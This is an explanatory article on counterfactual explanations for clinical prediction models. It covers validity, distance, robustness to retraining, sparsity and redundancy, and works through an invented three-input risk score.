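# Counterfactual explanations for clinical prediction: validity, sparsity and redundancy as evaluation criteria

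## What is a counterfactual explanation of a clinical prediction?

A counterfactual explanation describes how a patient's record would have to differ for a model to make a different prediction. For example, a patient might be told, "The model puts you at high risk, but if your fasting glucose had been 5.4, it would have put you at low risk." The copy of the record with 5.4 in place of the real value is the counterfactual, and the one with the patient's actual values is the original record.

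Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's chance of a future event from data that a health service already holds, such as age, past treatment and test results. A 2025 study protocol in epilepsy, *Developing and validating a clinical prediction model*, gives the familiar example of CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which uses seven everyday items to predict stroke in people with atrial fibrillation and helps doctors decide about anticoagulants. Other models are much larger. The neural network used in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) takes 55 inputs over time and scores how likely a ward patient is to die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

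A risk score affects care only once someone chooses a decision threshold, the score at which a patient moves from one predicted class to the other. Brown and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of risk. In *Update of a prediction model for postoperative shoulder stiffness*, four surgeons chose three thresholds (25%, 15% and 10%), knowing that about 10% of patients develop stiffness. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a 2024 guide to testing such models, recommends agreeing on the threshold in advance with clinicians and patients, and acknowledges that no single value will suit every setting. The threshold determines the score that a counterfactual has to reach.

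### A worked example

The following model and patient are invented. The model has three inputs: fasting glucose in mmol/L, body mass index (BMI) and systolic blood pressure in mmHg.

$$\text{score} = 0.8\,(\text{glucose}-5.5) + 0.1\,(\text{BMI}-25) + 0.02\,(\text{pressure}-120)$$

A score of 1.0 or more means high risk. The patient's glucose of 6.5, BMI of 31 and blood pressure of 140 contribute 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 1.8. Here are four counterfactuals, with the changed values in bold.

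| Record | Glucose | BMI | Pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5 | 31 | 140 | 1.8 |
| A | **5.4** | 31 | 140 | 0.92 |
| B | **6.0** | **26** | 140 | 0.9 |
| C | **5.5** | **27** | **130** | 0.4 |
| D | 6.5 | **25** | **120** | 0.8 |

All four fall below 1.0, so the model would call each of them low risk. With a threshold of 0.85, it would no longer call A and B low risk. The calculation only covers the model's prediction, so it doesn't show whether lowering this patient's glucose would keep them well.

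One patient can easily have four counterfactual explanations, and a search could find many more. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) warns that records at a similar distance from the original may differ from it in quite different inputs, so the explanation a patient receives depends partly on the program that produced it and its settings. Most definitions require the smallest change that produces the desired prediction, but "smallest" is hard to define.

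### The 2017 proposal

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper on law and machine learning, is the usual starting point. It aimed for explanations that a layperson could use to understand, contest or change an automated decision without learning how the algorithm works. Its example was a refused loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score *p* because certain inputs had certain values, and that it would have returned *p′* if those inputs had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible, an idea taken from philosophers' discussion of the "closest possible world".

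They turned this into a minimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the original record, *x′* the candidate counterfactual, *f* the model and *y′* the target score. The squared term is the prediction loss, which grows as the candidate's score moves away from the target, and *d* is the distance between the candidate and the original record. The weight λ sets how heavily the prediction loss counts relative to distance. The procedure solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the candidate's score is close enough to the target.

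For the invented patient, λ has to rise before the prediction changes. Suppose the target score is 0.9 and a 0.5 fall in glucose adds one unit of distance, while changing BMI or blood pressure enough to have the same effect on the score adds more. At λ = 1 the original record has the lowest total loss, because any change would add more distance than it removed from the prediction loss. At λ = 5 the best candidate lowers glucose to about 5.7 and scores 1.15, which is still high risk. At λ = 25 glucose falls to about 5.4 and the score to 0.95, which changes the prediction. As λ grows further, the score approaches 0.9 but never reaches it.

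Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on a database of women of Pima heritage. It used eight inputs, including age, BMI and number of pregnancies, to give a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1. They then asked what would have to differ for each woman to score 0.5. For one woman, the answer was a two-hour insulin level of 154.3. For another, it was a glucose of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. With these values, each woman would score 0.51, so if a clinic's threshold were 0.5, a woman who began above it would still be above it. The explanations also omit the original values, so a reader cannot tell how far, or in which direction, the insulin would have to move.

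Later definitions deal with the first of these problems by accepting a range of scores instead of a single target. In *counterfactuals*, the paper behind a software package of that name, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) let the user specify an interval of acceptable predictions and apply no penalty to a score inside it. For the invented patient, that interval is everything below 1.0. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, which introduced the widely used DiCE library, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) point out that if the target is the label 0 or 1, a squared loss keeps pushing the score after it has crossed the threshold, so the patient's record changes more than the decision required. They replace it with a loss that drops to zero once the score clears the threshold by a fixed margin.

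### Measuring distance

Proximity is how far the changed values lie from the original ones. Raw differences are useless for this, since one unit of glucose is a large change and one unit of blood pressure is almost nothing. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a patient's value from the median:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

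Dividing each change by the input's MAD means that a large change in an input that varies a lot between patients adds little to the distance, and a few extreme patients hardly affect the scale. Suppose the MADs in the invented population are 0.5 for glucose, 3 for BMI and 10 for pressure. Counterfactual A is then 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2 from the original record, B is 2.7, D is 4.0 and C is 4.3.

Their experiment on law students shows how much the scaling matters. A network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. With unscaled squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid codes, the nearest record with an average prediction raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the MAD formula, that student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the exam score changed.

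The formula also adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, which tends to concentrate the change in few inputs. For the invented patient, the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold is in glucose alone, because glucose moves the score by 0.4 per MAD, against 0.3 for BMI and 0.2 for pressure. If the scaled differences are squared, the nearest record on the threshold has glucose of about 5.95, BMI of about 28.5 and pressure of about 134.5. This is harder to explain because every input has moved a little.

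Clinical records also include inputs with no natural scale, such as sex or smoking status. Dandl and colleagues use the Gower distance, which handles both numerical and categorical inputs. For a numerical input, it divides the difference by the range of values in the data. For a categorical input, it counts 1 if the category has changed and 0 if it has not. It then averages these values over all inputs, giving a number between 0 and 1. Mothilal and colleagues keep the MAD for numerical inputs and count mismatches for categorical ones.

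The choice between the range and the MAD can change which counterfactual is closer to the patient. Suppose the invented population has a range of 10 for glucose (a few patients have very high values), 30 for BMI and 100 for pressure. The Gower distances are then 0.04 for A, 0.07 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.13 for D. C is now closer to the patient than D, whereas D was closer under the MAD, because a few extreme glucose values widen the range and so shrink the distance for every glucose change. The MAD has a different weakness. If more than half the patients share one value for a feature, its MAD is zero and the division fails. Neither the range nor the MAD measures how hard a change would be for the patient. Mothilal and colleagues make this point about education, where a new degree is hard to get however common degrees are.

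### How attribution differs

Most clinicians who have seen a model's output explained have probably seen feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP starts from the average prediction, adds the patient's values one at a time, records how much each addition changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. The shares add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent inputs, each share is the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. If the population averages are 5.5 for glucose, 25 for BMI and 120 for blood pressure, the invented patient's shares are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

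That ranking is correct, but it does not include an altered record. Returning glucose to the average of 5.5 gives a score of exactly 1.0, which is still high risk, although a clinician might well infer from the ranking that glucose is what makes this patient high risk. Counterfactual D changes the prediction without changing glucose.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives sharper examples. In one, a system with three yes-or-no inputs produces a score of 22 against a threshold of 1, and SHAP assigns the inputs weights of 6, 6 and 10. Removing the input with the weight of 10 lowers the score to 2, so the decision stands. If SHAP is applied to the decision instead of the score, that input's weight correctly drops to zero, and the other two get 0.5 each. Both of those inputs must change to reverse the decision. But they also get 0.5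 each in a different system where changing either one is enough, so the weights can't distinguish the two cases. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that this is not a flaw in attribution methods, which were not designed to explain decisions.

Counterfactuals, conversely, can omit inputs that contribute to the prediction. Counterfactual A leaves BMI unchanged, although BMI supplies a third of the patient's score. Wachter and colleagues warn more generally that when a counterfactual leaves an input unchanged, this is not evidence that the input was irrelevant.

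Writers disagree about whether a counterfactual answers the question "why?" Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, say that it does not do so explicitly, but instead shows how to reach a different result. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think it does, because it identifies the inputs that caused the system's decision. The dispute is partly about two different kinds of explanation, which Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formally distinguish in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. The first is a part of the original record where any other values would have changed the decision. The second is a set of new values that changes the decision when put into the record. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing programs produce the second kind, and A to D are of that kind. The invented patient has no explanation of the first kind, because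 changing glucose to 7.0, for example, leaves the patient at high risk.

### Inputs that may change, and access to the model

The distance formula allows a counterfactual to make the patient younger. In the law-school experiment, the nearest records for black students changed their race. This showed that the network had learned a bias from its data, but no student could act on it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a medical example in which a man is told that he would not have received a heart-attack warning if he were a woman. The explanation is true of the system but useless to him.

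Programs such as DiCE therefore let the user mark some inputs as fixed and set limits on the rest. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, a 2026 study that used DiCE to find laboratory values that would shift a prediction of cirrhosis towards a healthier class, set a permitted range for each marker. Fernández-Loría and colleagues assign a penalty to changing each input, and an infinite penalty rules the change out. Deciding which inputs can change needs clinical judgement, as age can rise but never fall, and blood pressure is changeable only in the sense that treatment may move it. If the invented patient's doctor thinks BMI cannot realistically change in the next few months, B, C and D are ruled out and only A is left.

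Checking a counterfactual only requires entering the altered record into the model and reading the new score. *GeCo* (2021) describes a model used this way as an oracle, which returns a prediction for any record and nothing else. This is usually called black-box access. A hospital that has bought a proprietary risk score may have only this access, if the supplier lets it submit hypothetical records. Mothilal and colleagues consider it an advantage that a counterfactual is always true of the model, whereas some attribution methods describe a simpler approximation of it. This advantage doesn't apply to the invented score, whose attributions are exact, but it matters more for a large network.

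Finding a counterfactual can require more access to the model than its predictions. Wachter and colleagues searched with a gradient method, which needs to know how the score responds to tiny changes in every input, and DiCE in its original form also assumed a model that supplies this information. The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box", holds for the person who receives the explanation, who does not need to see inside the model. Other search methods, including random and genetic search, use only the model's predictions.

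## Does the proposed change alter the prediction, and would it after retraining?

If the model still gives its old prediction for the altered record, the explanation is false. Validity, also called the success rate or flip rate in some papers, is the share of counterfactuals that receive the desired prediction. All four counterfactuals in the worked example are valid. Averages over many patients are harder to interpret because researchers disagree about the denominator.

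### What the percentage counts

Suppose a program has to find four counterfactuals for each of three patients.

| Patient | Requested | Returned | Valid | Valid, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Five of the six returned records are valid (83%), but the program had to find twelve, and five out of twelve is 42%. Two of the three patients (67%) got at least one valid counterfactual. Mothilal and colleagues divide the number of unique valid counterfactuals by the number requested, which gives four out of twelve, or 33%.

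All four figures describe the same output. The 67% is the most useful to a clinician who wants one explanation per patient. The 83% is the easiest to inflate, since a program can raise it by returning nothing for difficult patients. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, address this by reporting both coverage, the share of requests for which the program returns anything, and base validity, the share of returned records that get the desired prediction. Here coverage is 50% and base validity is 83%, and their product is the 42%.

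The choice of denominator matters most for programs that return many records. MOC is a genetic search that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate records. It returns a Pareto set, the candidates that no other candidate beats on one criterion without doing worse on another. Validity is one of MOC's four criteria, so a record that fails to change the prediction can stay in the set because it lies very close to the original. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, compared MOC with their own genetic search, which puts validity first and returns one record per case. Across five datasets and three kinds of model, about 45% of MOC's records were valid, compared with about 94% of theirs.

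The share of valid records understates how often MOC gave a patient a valid counterfactual. For a neural network trained on the Pima diabetes data, MOC returned about 93 records per patient, and 62% of them were valid. The average patient therefore had more than 50 valid counterfactuals, and a user could discard the invalid ones by running the model. The share of patients with at least one valid counterfactual from MOC would have been close to 100%, since the study added patients until 50 of them had one from every program.

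One weakness of scores per patient is that repeated attempts raise them. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) compared several search programs, running each five times per case and keeping the best result. A search that succeeds on 40% of independent runs will succeed at least once in five runs for about 92% of cases. They ran one slow program only three times per case, so its success rate isn't strictly comparable with the others.

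Two smaller differences affect the validity score. With three risk classes, a move from high to medium is a success if any new prediction counts and a failure if the target is low. Some programs also grade failures instead of counting them. MOC gives a valid candidate 0 and any other candidate its distance from the target range, so a probability of 0.35 against a required minimum of 0.5 scores 0.15. Grading helps a search because it separates near misses from distant ones, but lower scores are better, and their average is not comparable with the percentage of candidates that are valid.

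### Perfect scores by construction

Some methods always produce valid counterfactuals. The simplest finds the nearest real patient in the training data whom the model already places in the desired class, and returns that patient's record. Researchers call this a native counterfactual, as opposed to a synthetic one that a program constructs. Its validity is 100% by design, provided that the method selects the patient by the model's prediction and not by their actual outcome.

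Suppose the nearest low-risk patient in the invented population has a glucose of 5.2, a BMI of 24 and a blood pressure of 118. That record scores −0.38, so it is valid. But its MAD distance from the original is 7.1, compared with 2.2 for A, and it changes every input, so the reader cannot tell which change mattered.

A fallback has the same effect and is harder to spot. When its usual search fails, the program loosens its limits, pushes the values further or substitutes a real record. Virgolin and Fracaros had to add such a repair step for LORE, a program that explains a prediction with rules about the inputs. Applying a rule to the original record did not always produce the target prediction, so they pushed the numerical values a little past the rule's limits, doubling the extra amount each time, for up to 15 attempts. LORE still succeeded in only 20% to 84% of cases, depending on the data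 and the model. It would have scored 100% with the same search if they had allowed a real record as a last resort.

Researchers can also reach a perfect score by choosing which patients to include. When Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with an earlier method for linear models, they averaged the scores only over cases where the earlier method had returned the requested number of counterfactuals. This is a fair way to compare the quality of the results, but it leaves out the earlier method's failures.

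A validity score of 1.0 is therefore little evidence of a good search. Most of the eight methods that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested returned a valid counterfactual for every request, but the methods differed widely in how much they changed the record. A paper that reports perfect validity should also report how often its fallback ran and how many patients it left out.

### Threshold and margin

Validity also depends on the decision threshold. Mothilal and colleagues' formula uses a probability of 0.5, a common default in software, but clinicians may act at much lower risks, as the shoulder surgeons did. If a clinic acts at 10% but its software keeps the default, the software classifies a patient with a 30% risk as low risk, so there is no high-risk prediction to explain. A patient with a 70% risk might get a counterfactual with a risk of 45%, which counts as valid although the clinic would still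 treat that patient as high risk.

Even with the right threshold, a search that stops as soon as the prediction changes will leave the record just past the threshold. Some researchers therefore require the score to pass it by a margin. For the invented patient, a margin of 0.15 rules out A and B, just as a threshold of 0.85 would, and a margin of 0.5 leaves only C. The validity of the same four records falls from 100% with no margin to 50% and then 25%. A margin also requires a larger change to the original record. To score 0.5 through glucose alone, the patient would need a glucose of about 4.9 instead of 5.4.

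The original DiCE search has a wide margin, since its loss reaches zero only when the predicted probability of the desired class is at least about 0.73. A later step shortens the explanation by resetting slightly changed features to their original values, as long as the predicted class stays the same. Because this step checks only the class, it can remove that margin.

### When the patient's values drift

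A margin matters because both the patient and the model change. If the invented patient follows counterfactual A but reaches a glucose of 5.5 instead of 5.4, the score is exactly 1.0, which is high risk. With C, glucose could end at 6.2 instead of 5.5 and the score would still be only 0.96.

Virgolin and Fracaros studied such shifts in general, treating the inputs that a counterfactual changes separately from those it leaves alone. For the changed inputs they consider setbacks, which push a value part of the way back to where it started. They prove that the smallest possible counterfactual fails under any setback. If it survived one, the resulting record would still have the desired prediction but would be closer to the original than the smallest counterfactual, which is a contradiction. The proof holds for any model. Programs seldom find the exact minimum, so real counterfactuals can usually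 tolerate a small setback. A, for example, tolerates one of just under 0.1. But the better a program is at minimising distance, the smaller the setback its counterfactuals can tolerate.

After a setback, the patient can make up the lost ground by continuing in the same direction. Shifts in the unchanged inputs are harder to correct. Virgolin and Fracaros give the example of blood pressure, which can rise when a patient takes anti-inflammatory drugs. Counterfactual A assumes that the pressure stays at 140. At 145 the score is 1.02, and if the pressure will not come down again, the patient can never reach the record that A describes. In this simple model, lowering glucose to 5.3 would compensate, but that is a new explanation, and a more complicated model might not offer one.

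Shifts in the changed inputs are also easier to guard against than shifts in the unchanged ones. For changed inputs, the search can add a penalty to each candidate equal to its largest plausible setback, which takes almost no computing time. For unchanged inputs, the largest shift may be harmless while a smaller one alters the prediction, so Virgolin and Fracaros draw 64 random variations of each candidate and count how many keep the candidate's prediction.

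They then tested how often an ordinary search finds the same answer as a robust search. With random forests (models that average many decision trees), the two searches agreed on the changed inputs for 4% of cases in a dataset on income and 84% in one on house prices. When the robust search guarded against both kinds of shift, agreement fell to 0% and 54%. These figures probably understate how often ordinary counterfactuals remain valid, because a counterfactual can differ from the robust search's answer and still withstand the shifts. The researchers chose the size of the shifts by hand, and none of their five datasets is clinical. For patient data, clinicians would have to supply those sizes, which seems feasible for blood pressure or glucose.

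Patients can also overshoot. A patient with a target glucose of 5.4 may reach 5.0 and expect to be at least as well off, but a nonlinear model can switch back to high risk. Doyle-Finch and Freitas test for this by moving each changed value further in the same direction, in ten steps, to the limit of the training data, and counting how many steps keep the new prediction. When they added this test to the search objective, the share of valid counterfactuals from their own search rose from 89% to 98%, while MOC's barely moved. Their motivating example is salary, where more is always better for a loan. But many clinical measurements are as dangerous when too low as when too high, so the test would penalise a model that correctly returned to high risk at a very low glucose.

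### When the model is retrained

Hospitals also update their models. Suppose retraining raises the BMI weight in the invented model from 0.10 to 0.12 and changes nothing else. The patient is still high risk, with a score of 1.92. Counterfactual A now scores 1.04 and fails, because a BMI of 31 adds more to the score than it did before. C scores 0.44 and remains valid. Of the four counterfactuals, A was the closest to the original record and C was the farthest.

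Both versions of the model may be sound, because for most prediction problems many different models are about equally accurate, a situation known as predictive multiplicity. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) examines how this affects counterfactuals. How much a patient must change to satisfy two models at once depends partly on how differently the models score people who receive an unfavourable prediction, and overall accuracy does not reveal this. In the invented case, a glucose just under 5.5 satisfies the old model, but the patient needs a glucose just under 5.35 to satisfy both.

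Using two sets of credit data, they generated counterfactuals for one model and checked them against other models whose error rates were within five percentage points of the first model's. Two of their methods looked for the smallest change, and a third searched only among records resembling those in the data. The third method's counterfactuals stayed valid on the other models more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes. This is consistent with the smallest change ending right beside one model's decision boundary, which similar models put in slightly different places. Records in well-populated regions of the data tend to lie further from the boundary.

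The most direct clinical test is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden, *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models* (Emekçi, 2026). It predicts readmission within 30 days using the Diabetes 130-US Hospitals dataset, which covers 1999 to 2008. Emekçi trained five XGBoost models (which add up many small decision trees) on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed. For each model, DiCE generated three counterfactuals for each of 50 patients, and could change only the length of stay and the numbers of laboratory tests, procedures and medications. Emekçi then ran all 750 counterfactuals through all five models.

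On average, a counterfactual was valid for 64.75% of the five models (95% confidence interval about 61% to 69%), and 26.53% of counterfactuals were valid for all five. This average is inflated because it includes the model that produced the counterfactual, for which validity is guaranteed. A counterfactual was valid for about 56% of the other four models on average. Changing the random seed, which has no medical meaning, therefore invalidated a counterfactual nearly half the time.

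The thesis also compares what the models' counterfactuals recommended:

| Comparison between models | Average score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs changed | 0.51 | Shared inputs as a fraction of all inputs that either counterfactual changed |
| Direction of change | 0.81 | Share of changes to an input that went the more common way (the minimum is 0.5) |
| Size of change | 0.85 | 1 minus the difference in size, as a fraction of the permitted range |

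Emekçi concludes that the models mostly disagree about which inputs to change but largely agree on the direction and size of the changes. The disagreement over inputs is well supported, since an overlap of 0.51 is low with only four inputs to choose from. The evidence for agreement is weaker. A direction score of 0.81 means that roughly one change in five went against the majority, so the same patient could have been told to have more tests based on one model and fewer based on another. Any two small changes will also get a high score for size. The thesis does not compare two DiCE runs on the same model, so some of the disagreement over inputs may come from the search. This does not affect the validity figures.

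Two features of the study limit how far those figures generalise. The models were weak, with an area under the curve of 0.689 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and fewer than one in five of the patients they flagged were readmitted. Stronger models might agree more. Emekçi also screened 121 patients to find 50 for whom DiCE could produce all three counterfactuals under every model. The results exclude the other 71, for whom a hospital would have had no complete set of explanations.

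Changing the seed is only one way to change a model. Kostrzewa and Zięba compared eight, including retraining on resampled data, adding or deleting patients, flipping some of the outcome labels and altering the network's architecture. They used four datasets, two of them medical (breast cancer and the Pima diabetes data), and built 200 changed versions of each original network. None of the counterfactual methods had access to these versions when generating explanations.

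Retraining with a new random start changed 4.6% of predictions on ordinary test cases, averaged over the datasets. On the breast cancer data, only 50% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method stayed valid after this retraining. Counterfactuals are deliberately placed near the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary affects them far more than it affects ordinary patients.

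Several research groups have built methods that aim to withstand such changes, and some come with mathematical guarantees. The guarantees usually cover small random changes to the network's weights, which altered fewer than 1% of predictions in these tests. One guaranteed method, APΔS, kept 94% of its breast cancer counterfactuals valid under these small changes, but only 11% after a restart and 16% after a change of architecture. Its guarantee held, but has little bearing on the changes a hospital would make when updating a model.

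Other methods did much better. RobX adds random noise to a candidate record and checks that the prediction stays stable. If it doesn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a real record whose prediction is stable. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals stayed valid for every dataset and kind of change. RNCE, another method with a guarantee, never fell below 95%, although its guarantee does not cover retraining either.

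Most papers measure robustness only among counterfactuals that were valid for the original model. On a wine quality dataset, ROAR-LIME scored 93.1% by this measure, but only 72.8% of its records had a valid counterfactual to begin with. The share of all records that received a counterfactual that stayed valid after retraining was therefore 67.8%.

More robust counterfactuals also tend to be farther from the original record. On all four datasets, APΔS gave the closest counterfactuals, and the strictest version of RobX gave the most robust and the farthest ones. But extra distance does not guarantee robustness. On a dataset of home-equity loans, the stricter RobX setting raised the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 and was no more robust than the milder one. Returning the nearest real record moved patients about as far as the robust methods did. It was nearly as robust as those methods on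 breast cancer, but 12 to 18 percentage points less robust on the other three datasets.

Other recent work looks for more direct ways to set this trade-off. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a generator that learns from a collection of plausible models. The user chooses the minimum average probability that those models must give to the desired class, which is the same margin measured across many models instead of one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, covers methods that return a region of acceptable values instead of a single point. For a patient, "glucose below 5.3" is probably more useful than "glucose of 5.4", and it is easier to keep to.

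### Validity in language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After answering, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different, specified option correct, and then answer the altered question. In one success, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled the correct heparin dose. A valid change had to be plausible and limited in scope as well as change the answer, and only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma, a medical model, did best with 63.3%, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. The stricter definition partly explains why these rates are lower than those for tables of measurements. In 175 failures the answer did change but the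 model had rewritten too much of the case, so at least 403 attempts (45%) would have been valid by the usual definition. Other models did most of the judging, and no clinician checked the results. The six included small and older models such as GPT-4o mini, so the rates are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

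## How many inputs must change, and is every change needed?

A valid counterfactual can change more inputs than necessary. Counterfactual A changes only the invented patient's glucose, while C changes glucose, BMI and blood pressure, and the model predicts low risk for both. Sparsity is the number of inputs a counterfactual changes. Redundancy is the number of those changes that a user could undo, each on its own, without losing the desired prediction.

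### Counting the changes

For a model with *d* inputs, the count is

$$\text{sparsity}(x,x') = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}[x_k \neq x'_k]$$

The bracket equals 1 if input *k* differs between the two records and 0 otherwise. A scores 1, B and D score 2, and C scores 3. The count does not depend on the size of a change, so lowering glucose to 5.4 or to 3.0 scores 1 in both cases. Doyle-Finch and Freitas therefore define distance as a separate measure.

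Papers report the number of changed inputs in several ways. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, divides it by the total number of inputs. Mothilal and colleagues subtract that share from 1 to get the share of inputs left unchanged, so higher is better. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) describes sparsity as the number of changed inputs, but its printed formula counts the unchanged ones, which is probably a slip.

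| Convention | A | B | C | D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Lower |
| Share changed (Pawelczyk and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Lower |
| Share unchanged (Mothilal and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Higher |
| Number unchanged (formula printed by Redelmeier and colleagues) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Higher |

A score of 0.67 could belong to A or to B, depending on the convention. The name also varies, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) calls the same property "minimality". Shares are hard to compare between models with different numbers of inputs. Changing ten of 55 inputs leaves 82% unchanged, which looks better than A's 67%, although A changes only one input.

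### Why fewer changes, and how few?

The practical argument for changing few inputs is that a patient can more easily change one thing than five. A short explanation also shows the reader which input made the difference. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, add that people subject to a decision care about the few variables that decided their own case and care little about how many the whole model uses.

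Sun and colleagues use the Sparse Explanation Value to measure how many inputs must change. They choose a reference record that is typical of the opposite class, then find the smallest number of inputs that have to take the reference values before the prediction changes. Suppose the reference for the invented patient has a glucose of 5.2, a BMI of 24 and a blood pressure of 118. Setting glucose alone to 5.2 gives a score of 0.76, which is no longer high risk, so the Sparse Explanation Value is 1. With a reference of 5.5, 25 and 120, changing glucose alone gives a score of 1.0, which is still high risk, and the value rises to 2. The result depends heavily on how the reference is chosen. For one applicant in their credit data, four ways of choosing it gave explanations with one, two, three and three changes.

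The evidence for a particular limit is thin. *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic Counterfactuals (ONB-MACF)* (Pascual-Triana, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) says there is no consensus on the best number but gives one to three changes as the recommended range. That range comes from an earlier review, and the paper's own experiments score programs and don't test readers. Researchers who favour sparse models sometimes cite George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. This would allow more than three changes, and it concerns how much people can hold in mind, not whether they understand or act on a prediction. One to three changes is a sensible convention, but it isn't a tested standard, so averaging four doesn't show that a program is inadequate.

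A short explanation also need not make medical sense. Sun and colleagues illustrate their method with a small decision tree for stroke. The patient has diabetes and obesity but neither hypertension nor high blood fats, and the tree predicts a stroke. The shortest explanation changes one input, stating that the tree would have predicted no stroke if the patient had high blood fats. The next one needs two changes, removing the diabetes and adding hypertension.

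An explanation that changes very few inputs may have to change them by a large amount. Sun and colleagues give the example of a 21-year-old whose loan application would succeed with 15 years of credit history instead of three, which would mean having had credit since age six. For the invented patient, changing blood pressure alone would alter the prediction only if it fell from 140 to below 100. Few doctors would prefer that to D, which lowers BMI to 25 and blood pressure to 120.

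### What counts as one change

The number of changes depends on how the model's designers encoded the record. Many models cannot use a categorical input such as smoking status directly, so designers split it into one column per value, each holding 0 or 1 (a one-hot encoding). When a current smoker becomes a former smoker, the "current" column goes from 1 to 0 and the "former" column from 0 to 1, so counting columns gives two changes where a reader would see one. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoided this by reducing each categorical input to two groups, the most frequent value and everything else, because several of the methods they compared could not handle more. This makes the count correct, but the explanation can no longer distinguish between the less common values.

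Derived values cause a similar problem. Suppose a model takes both weight and BMI, and the patient is 1.75 m tall. Lowering BMI from 31 to 27 means going from about 95 kg to 83 kg, so a single weight loss changes two inputs. Census data has the same overlap. In one example from *CounterFlowNet* (2026), a never-married person listed as "other relative" becomes a married person listed as "wife", so one marriage counts as two changes.

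For time series, the number of changed inputs is almost arbitrary. If a ward model like Brown and colleagues' received hourly readings for a day, a nurse would count a steadily lower heart rate as one change, while a program that compared the readings one by one would count 24.

Rounding also affects how many inputs count as changed. A search that uses unrounded values may return a blood pressure of 139.998 for a patient whose actual value is 140, and this counts as a change. DiCE avoids this by rounding each value to the precision of the training data.

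A study that compares sparsity scores should state whether it counted columns, inputs or clinical facts, because a difference of one or two changes between programs may come from the encoding.

### Testing each change alone

Sparsity can't show whether the changes were necessary. B changes two inputs and needs both. C changes three, and the model would accept fewer.

Pawelczyk and colleagues test for this by restoring one changed input to its original value, keeping the other changes, and running the model again. If the model still gives the desired prediction, that change was unnecessary and the redundancy count goes up by one. The test then moves to the next input. Applying the test to C gives the following results.

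| Record | Glucose | BMI | Pressure | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5.5 | 27 | 130 | 0.4 | Low risk |
| Glucose restored | 6.5 | 27 | 130 | 1.2 | High risk |
| BMI restored | 5.5 | 31 | 130 | 0.8 | Low risk |
| Pressure restored | 5.5 | 27 | 140 | 0.6 | Low risk |
| BMI and pressure restored | 5.5 | 31 | 140 | 1.0 | High risk |

The BMI change and the pressure change each pass the test, so C has a redundancy of 2. But the last row shows that while either one can be removed, they can't both be.

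The nearest low-risk patient from the previous section (5.2, 24 and 118) is a more extreme case. Restoring glucose gives 0.66, restoring BMI gives 0.32 and restoring pressure gives 0.06. Each change is redundant on its own, but undoing all three would return the original high-risk patient, so a redundancy of 3 doesn't mean that all three changes can be dropped together.

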